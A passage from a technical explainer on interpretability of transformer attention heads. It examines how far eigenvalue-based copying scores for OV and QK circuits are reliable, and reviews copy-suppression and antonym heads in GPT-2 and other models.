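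"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tries two alternatives to the eigenvalue score. The first uses the diagonal of the token-level OV circuit, whose entries leaned strongly positive. The second measures how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least has its own logit among the few it raises most, which allows for variants with a capital letter or a leading space. These definitions can disagree. In a two-token circuit with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1), each token raises its own logit by 1 and the other's by 3, so the circuit passes the diagonal test but fails the strict version of the second. Its eigenvalues are 4 and −2, which gives a score (their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values) of 0.33. The circuit is symmetric, so non-normality doesn't explain the disagreement.

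Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue score because mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely by default and because, in the trained models, the score matched both manual inspection and the other definitions. They also had reason to distrust definitions based on single tokens, since in slightly larger models they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. An eigenvector can represent a group of words that share such features, whereas a diagonal entry concerns only one token.

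### Why the sign is more reliable than the size

The eigenvalues of a matrix sum to its trace, even if the matrix is non-normal, so the numerator of the token-level score is the sum of every token's effect on its own logit. A positive score therefore means that the average effect is positive. A head that raises every token's own logit must have a positive score, which explains much of the score's success. But a few tokens that strongly lower their own logits can outweigh the rest. For example, a diagonal circuit with entries 1, 1, 1 and −9 raises three of four tokens' own logits but scores −0.5.

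The average also gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, so thousands of rare tokens can outweigh the common ones that make up most text. And it includes changes that don't affect the softmax output. For example, if every entry of a circuit is 1, attending to any token raises all logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged, but the score is still 1 because the only non-zero eigenvalue is positive. Subtracting each column's mean before computing the score removes this problem.

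The denominator causes more trouble because it can miss large effects of a head. For any matrix, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values is at most the sum of the singular values, with equality for normal matrices. In the triangular form of a matrix, entries above the diagonal increase the sum of the singular values but don't change the eigenvalues. The matrix B from the previous section has a score of 1, but dividing the same trace by the sum of its singular values gives 0.18. A score near 1 therefore shows that the eigenvalues agree in sign, but not how much of the head's output they describe.

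### Eigenvalues measure what a head reads back

For a low-rank head there is a more concrete way to see what the eigenvalues leave out. Take a vector z with 64 entries, the size of a value vector. The head writes it to the residual stream as W_O z. If the same head then read its own output, it would obtain W_V W_O z. Suppose this equals λz. Multiplying both sides by W_O gives

(W_O W_V)(W_O z) = λ(W_O z),

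so W_O z is an eigenvector of the OV matrix with eigenvalue λ. The documentation of TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, gives this argument in one line in *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*. It works in the other direction too: if the OV matrix has an eigenvector x with λ ≠ 0, then W_V x is an eigenvector of W_V W_O with the same eigenvalue.

The non-zero eigenvalues of a head's OV matrix measure how much of its own output the head would read back, and with what sign, though the head never reads that output in an ordinary forward pass. They do not measure how much the head writes. If W_V W_O is zero, the head writes entirely outside the subspace it reads, and all the eigenvalues are zero however large its output is. The eigenvalues are therefore informative about copying only to the extent that copying means writing in the same directions the head reads.

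That condition can fail for a head that copies perfectly. If a model embeds its tokens along one set of directions and reads its logits from another, a copying head must move information from the first set to the second. Its OV matrix may then have only zero eigenvalues, even though its token-level OV circuit is close to the identity. This could partly occur in the models Elhage and colleagues studied, since their joint analysis of the embedding and unembedding showed some dimensions that both use and others that only one uses.

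A previous-token head is a real example of copying into new directions. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes how, in two-layer attention-only models, the previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embedding. To the extent that the previous-token head does not read the new subspace, this copying contributes nothing to its OV eigenvalues.

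The token-level circuit also has a read-back interpretation. Its non-zero eigenvalues are those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which describes a longer loop. The head writes a vector, the unembedding turns it into logits, the embedding turns those logits back into a residual-stream vector as though they were token weights, and the head reads the result. This loop is the better one to examine for next-token prediction because it compares the tokens a head reads with the tokens it promotes.

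### What an untrained head looks like

Judging a trained head's eigenvalues requires a baseline from random weights. One such baseline uses the dimensions of GPT-2 small and draws the entries of W_O and W_V independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/768.

Each entry of the 768 × 768 OV matrix is a sum of 64 products, and each product has variance 1/768². The squared Frobenius norm therefore averages 768² × 64/768² = 64. The matrix has 64 non-zero singular values, so their root-mean-square is 1. Random matrix theory predicts that nearly all of them lie between about 0.61 and 1.43.

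The eigenvalues come from the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O. Each entry is a sum of 768 products, each with variance 1/768², so the entry's variance is 768/768² = 1/768. The eigenvalues of a large n × n random matrix with entries of variance s² fill a disc of radius s√n, which here is √(64/768), or about 0.29. An untrained head writes vectors about as long as the vectors it reads, but judging by its eigenvalues, it would seem to shrink everything to less than a third of its length.

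When eigenvalues evenly fill a disc centred on zero, their mean squared magnitude is half the squared radius. Here the squared radius is 1/12, so the squared magnitudes of the 64 eigenvalues sum to about 64 × (1/12)/2, or 2.7, compared with a squared norm of 64. This gives the 4 percent share and the departure of 0.98 reported earlier for random weights. Since random weights are already this non-normal, non-normality alone is not evidence of learning. A much lower departure in a trained head would be, because it would mean that training had aligned the head's reading and writing directions.

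The same calculation gives the range of scores to expect by chance. The trace has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the eigenvalues' absolute values sum to about 12, so the score has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Even a score of 0.1 would be more than four standard deviations from zero. This supports Elhage and colleagues' view that mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely by default.

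But a small alignment is enough to produce a very high score. Suppose the columns of W_O are orthogonal unit vectors, and each row of W_V is 0.3 times the matching column plus a random vector scaled to keep the row's length near 1. The eigenvalues still fill a disc of radius about 0.28, but its centre moves from 0 to 0.3, so essentially all of them have a positive real part.

| | Untrained head | Partly aligned head | Perfect copier (W_V = W_Oᵀ) |
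|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | disc of radius 0.29 around 0 | disc of radius 0.28 around 0.3 | all 1 |
| Typical singular value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Departure from normality | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue copying score | 0 ± 0.02 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Trace divided by sum of singular values | about 0 | 0.30 | 1 |

The partly aligned head scores almost as high as the perfect copier. But when its input lies along a row of W_V, its output points roughly 73 degrees away from that input, so most of the output is perpendicular to the input. The score is therefore good at detecting that a head does some copying, but it poorly measures how much of the head's output is copying.

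The narrow chance range applies to the OV matrix with random weights. At the token level, the trained embedding and unembedding also shape the spectrum. Elhage and colleagues report that these matrices concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves fewer sizeable eigenvalues, so extreme scores are more likely by chance. If the embedding and unembedding interacted through only one direction, the circuit would have one non-zero eigenvalue, and even a random head would score exactly 1 or −1. A suitable null model would randomise the head's weights but keep the trained embedding and unembedding.

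An example in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows how noisy the score becomes with few nonzero eigenvalues. A random 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2 has eigenvalues of −6.29 and 2.31 and singular values of 8.31 and 5.40. Its score is −0.46, which might be mistaken for moderate suppression in a trained head.

*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) finds that between 76 and 99 percent of heads, depending on the model, have attention-score matrices that are more symmetric than a random baseline. Some are almost entirely symmetric and therefore nearly normal. These matrices determine where heads attend, so the result does not apply to OV matrices, but it shows that training can make a head's matrix very different from a random one.

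### How later work uses the score

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens instead of by eigenvalues, explaining that eigenvalue analysis becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs. In small attention-only models, they found that their behavioural measure of copying correlates well with the eigenvalue score. This is the most direct evidence that the score reflects what heads do, but it comes from the kind of model where the score was already most plausible.

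For the matching side of induction, they used only the trace. They took the matrix that links a head's queries to each earlier head's output, weighted these matrices by how consistently each earlier head attends to the previous token, summed them and computed the trace. This score has no denominator, so it reflects size as well as sign and avoids the inflation that non-normality causes. It also correlated well with behaviour in the small models.

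TransformerLens made the score easy to compute in larger models. Its demonstration notebook calculates it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and calls the formula "a bit of a hack" that seems to work well in practice. Head 11 in layer 11 (counting both from zero) has a high score. The notebook also compares scores from the OV matrices with scores from the token-level circuits. The two correlate highly but not perfectly, and the notebook does not explain the outliers. Under the read-back interpretation, they may be heads whose reading and writing directions match in the residual stream but not through the vocabulary, or the reverse.

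The score is safest to rely on when someone has also inspected the matrix. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses it to identify second-layer heads that copy negatively, and a plot of one head's OV circuit resembles a negative identity matrix. Any multiple of the identity is a normal matrix, so for a head close to that form, the eigenvalues describe both the direction and the size of its effect.

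Two other papers describe the score differently, as the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the original formula to OV and QK matrices but uses this label, although one reported value is −0.65 and a fraction cannot be negative. *ReDeEP* (2024), which detects hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents, describes the original method the same way. It describes the calculation as too computationally demanding for large models and instead uses an estimate based on the trace and Gershgorin's theorem, which places every eigenvalue in a disc around some diagonal entry.

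Using the trace in place of the eigenvalues is unnecessary, because the order-reversing identity reduces the problem to a matrix the size of the head dimension, which is 128 × 128 in the Llama-2-7B model that *ReDeEP* studies. It can also mislead, because a positive trace does not imply that most eigenvalues are positive. For example, the eigenvalues 9, −1, −1 and −1 give a trace of 6, although three of the four are negative. *ReDeEP* also ranks heads partly by the absolute value of the trace, so a head that strongly suppresses what it reads can rank highly as a copying head.

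Different measures of copying also have similar names, which adds to the confusion. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses "copy scores" to test whether a head reproduces a token from its input. The "copying score" in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures a head's direct contribution to logits on repeated random tokens. Neither involves eigenvalues. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead use *HeadVis*, an Anthropic tool for inspecting heads, to trace individual learned features through the OV circuit. In one induction head, a feature for "the current token is a newline" contributes to a feature for predicting a newline. They also found a head with three unrelated behaviours, which no single score could describe.

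Language models can now carry out spectral analysis of attention heads unprompted. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three character-level transformers, each with four layers of six heads, after removing the embeddings and unembeddings. Claude could do any computation on the weights but could not run the networks. In all 15 runs, it formed the QK and OV products, examined their spectra and compared composition between heads with random-matrix baselines. Its list of copying heads always included the measured induction head, but for two of the three models it also included heads with much lower induction scores. Kundu identified the true induction heads by their attention patterns, so the experiment confirms Claude's findings about where these heads attend but does not separately test whether their OV eigenvalues measured copying correctly.

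## Negative and complex eigenvalues in a two-head model and in QK matrices

Some researchers also interpret complex eigenvalues as a sign of rotation and extend eigenvalue analysis from OV to QK matrices. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* does both for a model small enough that these interpretations can be checked against other evidence.

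Rabin Adhikari trained this model on sequences of five tokens: a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a second marker. At the second marker, the model has to predict the name that occurred only once, so the answer is "John" for "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" for "John Mary John". The vocabulary is six names and the two markers. The residual stream has width 8, and the single attention layer has two heads of dimension 4, with no MLP and no layer normalisation. The model learned to answer all 60 possible sequences correctly. A version with one head of dimension 8 could not, and gave each of the two names a probability of about one half.

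At the token level, each head's OV and QK circuits have at most four non-zero eigenvalues.

| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| OV eigenvalues | Real and positive | Half real and positive, half complex with negative real parts |
| Adhikari's reading | Copies what it attends to | Copies in some dimensions, rotates and inverts in others, which subtracts from the other name's logit |
| QK eigenvalues | −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i | −17.5, and others that include complex ones |
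| Eigenvalue copying score of QK | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| Adhikari's reading | Roughly neutral | Strongly inhibits attention |

Four eigenvalues provide little evidence. A random 4 × 4 matrix with Gaussian entries has exactly one complex pair about 72 percent of the time, so the pair in the second head's OV circuit is not unusual. All four eigenvalues are real only one time in eight, and all are positive even less often. The first head's OV spectrum is more unusual by this comparison, though Gaussian matrices are only a rough null model for a product of trained weights.

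### What a complex pair means

When a real matrix M has a complex eigenvalue a + bi, the eigenvector is complex too. Write it as x + iy, where x and y are ordinary real vectors. Separating the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvector equation gives

Mx = ax − by and My = bx + ay,

so M maps the plane that contains x and y to itself. In a normal matrix, x and y are perpendicular and equally long. M then rotates every vector in the plane by the same angle and multiplies its length by √(a² + b²). For the pair 2.3 ± 1.6i, that would be a rotation of about 35 degrees and a factor of 2.8. A negative real part means a rotation of more than 90 degrees, so the output points partly against the input.

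In a non-normal matrix the plane can be skewed, and M then moves vectors around an ellipse instead of a circle. A normal matrix with eigenvalues ±2i gives every vector in the plane a quarter turn and doubles its length. The matrix with rows (0, −4) and (1, 0) has the same eigenvalues, but it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is the same length, and (0, 1) to (−4, 0), which is four times as long. The dot product of its output with its input is negative for (1, 1) and positive for (1, −1), although the real part of its eigenvalues is zero. The real part gives only the average of this dot product over all unit vectors in the plane. A complex pair with a negative real part therefore implies inversion on average, and finding out which tokens are affected requires knowing the plane, which Adhikari does not identify.

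### What the head outputs confirm

For independent evidence, Adhikari projected each head's output at the second marker onto the directions of the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference. The first head's output is closest to the sum. The second head's output is closest to the difference (correct minus incorrect), with smaller components along the correct name and the sum. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name and leaves the correct one.

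This fits well with the interpretation that the first head copies. The head attends to the first two names, its OV eigenvalues are positive, and its output contains both names. The projection alone is not conclusive, because a head that raised all six names equally would also write along the sum. The token-level OV entries would distinguish the two cases. Adhikari examined these entries for the one-head model, where each name strongly raises its own logit and slightly lowers the others.

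For the second head, the same projection could come from copying or from suppression, depending on where the head attends. Suppose its attention depends only on position, with weight α on the correct name and a total weight β on the two occurrences of the incorrect one. Let M_ab be the effect of attending to name b on the logit of name a. If we average the head's preference for the correct name over a sequence and the same sequence with the names swapped, the contributions of the positional embeddings and the markers cancel, leaving

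½ (α − β)(M_aa + M_bb − M_ab − M_ba).

The second bracket applies the symmetric-part test from the constructed matrices to the difference between the two names. It must be positive (copying) for a head that attends more to the correct name and negative (suppression) for one that attends more to the repeated name.

Another of Adhikari's experiments suggests which case applies. When every name had the same averaged embedding, the second head attended mainly to the third name, which is always a repeat. If the head divides its attention similarly for real names, β is larger than α, and attending to a name must lower that name's logit relative to the other's. This supports the suppressive half of the OV reading but doesn't test the rotation, because none of the projections measure rotation.

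Adhikari also describes the second head as attending to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. The head cannot detect this in an individual sequence. With only one layer, the query at the second marker is always the same, so each position's score is the sum of a name term and a position term. The third name therefore cannot affect the ratio of attention between the first two. A preference for the unrepeated name can still appear in averages if some names score higher than others. Suppose one of two names scores 2 higher than the other, and the third position scores 2 higher than the first two. If we ignore the markers, the average attention over the four possible sequences is 24 percent for the name that occurs once and 9 percent for the first copy of the repeated name.

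None of these experiments tests the QK readings. Only one row of the 8 × 8 token-level QK circuit, the one for the second marker, affects the answer, while the eigenvalues depend on all eight. The circuit also leaves out the positional embeddings, even though the first head's attention pattern stays the same when the names become indistinguishable. The eigenvalue of −17.5 does not necessarily indicate inhibition. An 8 × 8 matrix with −2.19 in every entry has an eigenvalue of about −17.5, but the softmax turns equal scores into uniform attention, as it would if every entry were zero.

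### Why QK eigenvalues mean something different

An OV matrix takes a vector and returns one, so its output can be compared with its input. A QK matrix W defines a bilinear form, which takes two vectors, the content x at a query position and the content y at a key position, and returns a number, the score xᵀWy. If y is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, the score is λ times the dot product of x and y. A negative λ therefore lowers the score when the query resembles the key and raises it when the query points the opposite way.

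Eigenvalues are useful for QK matrices when the query and key carry the same content. This is why Elhage and colleagues could use them for the matching side of induction heads, where the current token has to match a token recorded at an earlier position. Even then, adding a constant to a row of scores changes the eigenvalues but not the attention pattern. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) favours matching tokens and has eigenvalues 1 and 1. Subtracting 2 from every entry changes the eigenvalues to 1 and −3 and lowers the eigenvalue copying score from 1 to −0.5. Subtracting each row's mean before computing the eigenvalues removes this ambiguity, as subtracting column means does for an OV circuit.

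Many heads compare different kinds of content. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the vectors at both positions into learned features and compute how much each pair adds to the score. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". The heads that first carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" score highly mainly because first-name features in the query pair with key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The same vector need not appear on both sides, so an eigenvector describes this match poorly. The researchers also used the feature pairs to design an experiment. For the heads that later retrieve "Sally", they removed a key-side feature for names of aunts and uncles, and the model guessed generic aunt names instead. The method explains individual scores, but a position's attention also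 depends on the scores of the other positions.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Like any square matrix, a QK matrix W is the sum of its symmetric part S and its antisymmetric part T = (W − Wᵀ)/2. For two vectors x and y, S gives the average of the score from x to y and the score from y to x, and T gives half their difference. T contributes nothing when x = y. Its eigenvalues are purely imaginary.

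Splitting W into symmetric and antisymmetric parts often answers the question more directly than its eigenvalues do. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found more symmetric QK matrices in models that predict a missing token from both sides than in models that predict the next token. They attribute the difference to two-sided training, which uses each pair of tokens in both directions. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, applied the same split to the score matrices that 1,776 heads produce on real text. The symmetric part usually had the larger norm, and in GPT-2 Large the antisymmetric part was larger in only 48 of the 720 heads.

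Jamil and Kapadia also call all 1,776 heads "dynamically unstable", because every score matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. That would matter if the model multiplied by the score matrix repeatedly, but it applies a softmax to the scores once. Their alternative architecture builds each score matrix from an antisymmetric matrix minus a positive diagonal one, so no eigenvalue can have a positive real part. With layer normalisation, it still reached a perplexity of 31.1 on held-out text, against 27.9 for standard attention (lower is better). If negative real parts prevented a head from attending to useful positions, this model should have done much worse.

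For the symmetric part, merely finding negative eigenvalues is uninformative. A vector's score with itself is the dot product of its query q and key k, and

q · k = ¼ |q + k|² − ¼ |q − k|².

*On attention heads and bilinear forms* proves that S has exactly one positive and one negative eigenvalue per head dimension whenever the query and key maps read independent directions. All 9,512 heads it examined fit this pattern. Generic weights of the size in Adhikari's model do too, so each head there would have four positive and four negative eigenvalues in S regardless of what it had learned. Training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. The positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 57 percent of the 9,512 heads, the negative outweigh the positive in 14 percent, and the rest are nearly balanced.

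The theorem is relevant to a more careful claim about suppression. In *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, Migliarini (2025) studied a head in layer 1 of GPT-2 small that attends from "red" to "blue" or "green" but not to another "red". S, the symmetric part of the head's QK matrix, reproduced this behaviour on its own. Migliarini attributed the behaviour to negative eigenvalues, counting 33 among the 64 largest by absolute value. In total, S has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues.

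Migliarini then scaled down the negative eigenvalues, and tokens' scores with themselves rose while related tokens still attended to one another. The rise was inevitable because a self-score is a sum of eigenvalues times squared projections, so shrinking the negative terms can never lower it in any head. Better evidence is that the symmetric part reproduces the full pattern, with low self-scores and high scores between related words. Negative eigenvalues can explain that pattern if the token vectors lie sufficiently along their eigenvectors.

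### Where complex QK eigenvalues add information

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, asked whether complex eigenvalues reveal anything about a head that the simple split does not. The study compares the antisymmetric share, which is the Frobenius norm of T divided by that of W, with the imaginary share, Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|. Both are high even without training, averaging 0.71 and 0.61 respectively in a null that keeps GPT-2 small's singular values but randomises their directions.

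In GPT-2 small, heads that attend to the previous token tend to have a high antisymmetric share, while induction heads tend to have a low one. Li had predicted a high share for induction heads. Their low share makes sense if they match a token against a copy of itself that an earlier head has moved to another position. Once the antisymmetric share is known, the imaginary share doesn't reliably help identify which heads attend to the previous token.

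The result depends on how a model represents position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. ALiBi lowers each attention score by a penalty that grows with distance. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) divides queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. In each of seven models, Li took the five strongest previous-token heads and ranked their imaginary shares among those of all the model's heads.

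| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of imaginary share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

The groups separate completely, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, the lowest probability possible with seven models. With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, which can be nearly symmetric, while with RoPE it can use the rotations. The contrast holds only for the strongest heads. Across all heads, the imaginary share also adds information in OPT, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, so a correlation over a whole model does not distinguish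 the schemes.

An ablation confirms that the rotations matter, but it does not directly test the eigenvalues. For each pair of rotated coordinates, a head's score contains a cosine term, which is the same for forward and backward distances, and a sine term, which distinguishes them. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time. In Pythia-410m, doing this to the strongest previous-token head raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. The effect was smaller for one previous-token head in each of the other two RoPE models. The QK matrix W describes the score at distance zero and contains only the cosine terms, so its eigenvalues did not change when the head lost its function. Under RoPE, the eigenvalues therefore at best correlate with how the head handles position.

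### Training with a spectral channel blocked

Li also trained two-layer attention-only models with penalties that pushed W towards symmetry or suppressed the sine terms. Each sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, so a model could succeed only by learning induction. Li ran each setting five times.

| Position scheme | Constraint | Time until induction formed |
|---|---|---|
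| Learned vectors | None | 600 steps |
| Learned vectors | Symmetric W | 2.9 times as long |
| RoPE | None | 940 steps |
| RoPE | Symmetric W | 1.7 times as long |
| RoPE | No sine terms | 1.4 times as long |

Every constraint delayed induction, but none prevented it or reduced final performance. In the RoPE models with a symmetric W, the previous-token head used the sine terms and attended just as it did without the constraint. In the RoPE models without sine terms, the head's scores followed a different pattern but still peaked at the previous token. A head can thus perform the same function with quite different spectra, so a missing spectral feature does not show that the head lacks the function.

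The spectrum did not predict the function during training either. Li examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Before the previous-token heads began to work, their spectra did not distinguish them from other heads. They began to rank high on a related measure, the sine terms' share of the rotary weights, at the same time as the behaviour appeared. The typical head's imaginary share fell from the random value of 0.61 to about 0.4 only afterwards, which made the previous-token heads stand out.

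## A suppression head in GPT-2 and a head that predicts antonyms

Researchers studying narrow tasks repeatedly found heads that made the correct answer less likely. "Negative name movers" did this to the name that should complete a sentence, and "anti-induction heads" did it to the token that an induction head would make more likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed that one of these heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), does much the same on ordinary text, where it improves the model's predictions on average. To answer questions that negative eigenvalues could not have answered, they tested the head's outputs token by token, then its attention, and then how much of its effect the two together explain.

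### How copy suppression works

Given the text "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small should predict "war". Copy suppression helps it do so in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 detects this prediction at the current position and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

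The second step depends on the QK matrix and the third on the OV matrix, so OV eigenvalues could at best establish the third.

To test the third step, one has to know what vector the head receives from the token it attends to. The raw embedding is a poor guide in GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and relies on its first MLP to rework each token's vector. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted the raw embeddings from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore used the output of the first MLP, computed for each token without information from any other token. They call this the effective embedding and write it MLP₀(W_E). The token-level OV circuit becomes

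W_U (W_O W_V) MLP₀(W_E).

This weakens the link between suppression and the eigenvalues of the OV matrix M. With a shared embedding matrix, and ignoring layer normalisation, a token's effect on its own logit in the usual circuit is xᵀMx, where x is its embedding. In the new circuit it is eᵀMf, where e is the token's unembedding vector and f is its effective embedding. The vectors e and f can point in quite different directions. In the extreme case where f = −e for every token, a head with M = −I would raise every token's own logit, even though all its eigenvalues are −1.

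### Ranking each token's effect on itself

Each column of the new circuit lists what attending to one token adds to every logit. McDougall and colleagues ranked the token's own logit within its column. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, it was among the ten logits that the head lowered most. Chance would put it there for about 0.02 percent of tokens. For 98.86 percent, it was in the bottom 5 percent. This criterion is loose, since the bottom 5 percent covers about 2,500 ranks, but only about 570 tokens fail it.

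A negative trace would have shown only a negative average, which a strongly suppressed minority of tokens could produce. Uniformly negative eigenvalues would not have been conclusive either. Reversing the signs on the diagonal of the earlier matrix P gives a circuit with rows (−5, −4) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues −3 and −1, yet attending to token 2 raises its probability from 50 to 99.3 percent. The rank test detects this because token 2's own logit is the highest in its column. Adding a constant to a whole column changes neither the ranks nor the softmax output.

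The test's weaknesses are that it doesn't measure the size of the effect and that it counts every vocabulary entry equally. The least suppressed tokens include "of", "the", "that" and "their", which are a tiny part of the vocabulary but a large part of English text.

McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test on text from OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They took every pair of positions where L10H7, at the later position, gave the earlier one more than 10 percent of its attention, and measured the head's direct effect on the logits. In 78.24 percent of these cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. This version gives more weight to tokens that the head often attends to, and its inputs are real residual-stream vectors, which contain information from the surrounding text. The figure drops only slightly, which is good evidence that the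 analysis of the weights describes how the head behaves on real text.

In 42 percent of the pairs, the attended token was in the bottom ten but another token was lower. In 90 percent of those cases, the lowest token was a variant of the attended token. For example, attending to "prisons" can suppress "prison" most. These effects lie off the diagonal, so the trace leaves them out. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a token together with related tokens.

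### When the head attends

The OV circuit determines a head's effect per unit of attention, so a head whose OV circuit suppresses every token in the vocabulary could still have little effect if it rarely attends to them. To find out when L10H7 attends, McDougall and colleagues computed its attention scores using a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a position where the model is about to predict that token, and tokens' effective embeddings as the keys, to represent earlier positions containing those tokens. For 95.72 percent of tokens, the key with the highest score was the predicted token's own.

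Because GPT-2 small embeds and unembeds with the same matrix, the head might merely be matching a token with an earlier copy of itself. A control experiment replaced the query with the token's effective embedding, which represents the token's presence at the current position. The matching keys then ranked much lower. This distinguishes a response to a predicted token from a response to a repeated one, which the OV matrix cannot do.

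The idealised inputs account for only part of the real attention pattern. In the cases where L10H7 helped most, reducing each key input to its effective-embedding component lowered attention to the relevant tokens by a median of 0.09, against an average of 0.21. Parts of the query other than the unembedding vector also matter, but McDougall and colleagues do not know what they represent.

### How much of the effect is suppression

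A head can pass all these tests and still do most of its work in other directions. The earlier example of a partly aligned head had a copying score of 0.90, although most of its output was perpendicular to its input. McDougall and colleagues addressed this with an ablation that removes everything except the proposed mechanism. They restricted the head in two ways:

- **Output:** From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lies along that token's unembedding vector, and only if it was negative.
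- **Attention:** They kept contributions only from the 5 percent of source tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point. To find these, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, a technique called the logit lens. They replaced the other contributions with averages.

They then compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For scale, they also replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average, a procedure called mean ablation. The share of the effect explained is

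1 − D_kept / D_mean,

where each D is an average KL divergence from the intact model. Copy suppression explained 76.9 percent by this measure. The output restriction alone preserved 81.1 percent and the attention restriction alone 95.2 percent. The first of these is the more telling number, since the head can write in 64 dimensions and the restriction leaves one per attended token.

L10H7 scored highest on this measure, but the same ablation also preserved more than 50 percent of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Using the absolute change in loss instead of KL divergence lowers L10H7's share to 45 percent. McDougall and colleagues also computed attention only from the unembedding directions in the query, without ablating the output. That preserved 25 percent, or 61 percent once they included related tokens and fitted a scale and an offset for each token. The experiments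 are better evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role than they are for any exact percentage.

All these tests concern the direct path from the head to the logits. A head could suppress a token on that path while later layers restored it. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues found that most of the effect on loss came through the direct path.

### Later tests of L10H7

Another head, L11H10, performs copy suppression to a lesser extent, as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing note in *All's Fair in Love and Love*. Other researchers had thought the two heads promoted factual recall and suppressed false statements. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then begin the same sentence again, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small gave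 the correct answer for 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised this to 5,274.

They then put the true answer in the first sentence, and the share of correct answers fell below 70 percent at the same tenfold setting. Extra attention should have done little harm if the heads suppressed only false answers, so the heads suppress repetition of a stated answer whether or not it is true. Because the intervention changes only attention, it also confirms causally that the OV effect is negative, since the model predicts a token less when these heads attend to it more.

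Copy suppression also occurs outside GPT-2 small, but it is weaker in the larger models examined so far. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) added results for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to a revised version of *Copy Suppression*. Both models have heads that suppress copying on ordinary text, but each head has a much smaller effect on the logits than in GPT-2 small. They suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. Some of the Llama-2 heads suppress copying on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens, so a test that used only repeated random tokens could miss them.

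### Heads that turn "hot" into "cold"

Antonym heads raise the logit of a word's opposite. One researcher searched for them in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, using 54 pairs such as "hot" and "cold". The researcher took each word's vector after the model's first block and passed it through every head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The score for each head was how often the opposite received the highest logit among the 108 test words. The best head in Pythia-1b scored a little over 60 percent. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as giving "soft" the highest logit for "loud", which the list paired with "quiet". The researcher judged by visual inspection that 11 of the 13 models had at least one antonym head.

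Across models, the largest OV eigenvalues of these heads had negative real parts, imaginary parts near zero and magnitudes near 1. A random sample of heads did not show this pattern, and neither did a head in Pythia-1b that raises both a word and its opposite. The researcher hypothesized that the corresponding eigenvectors are directions of meaning that the head reverses, and that other eigenvalues correspond to copying what opposites share, such as "north" and "south" both being compass directions.

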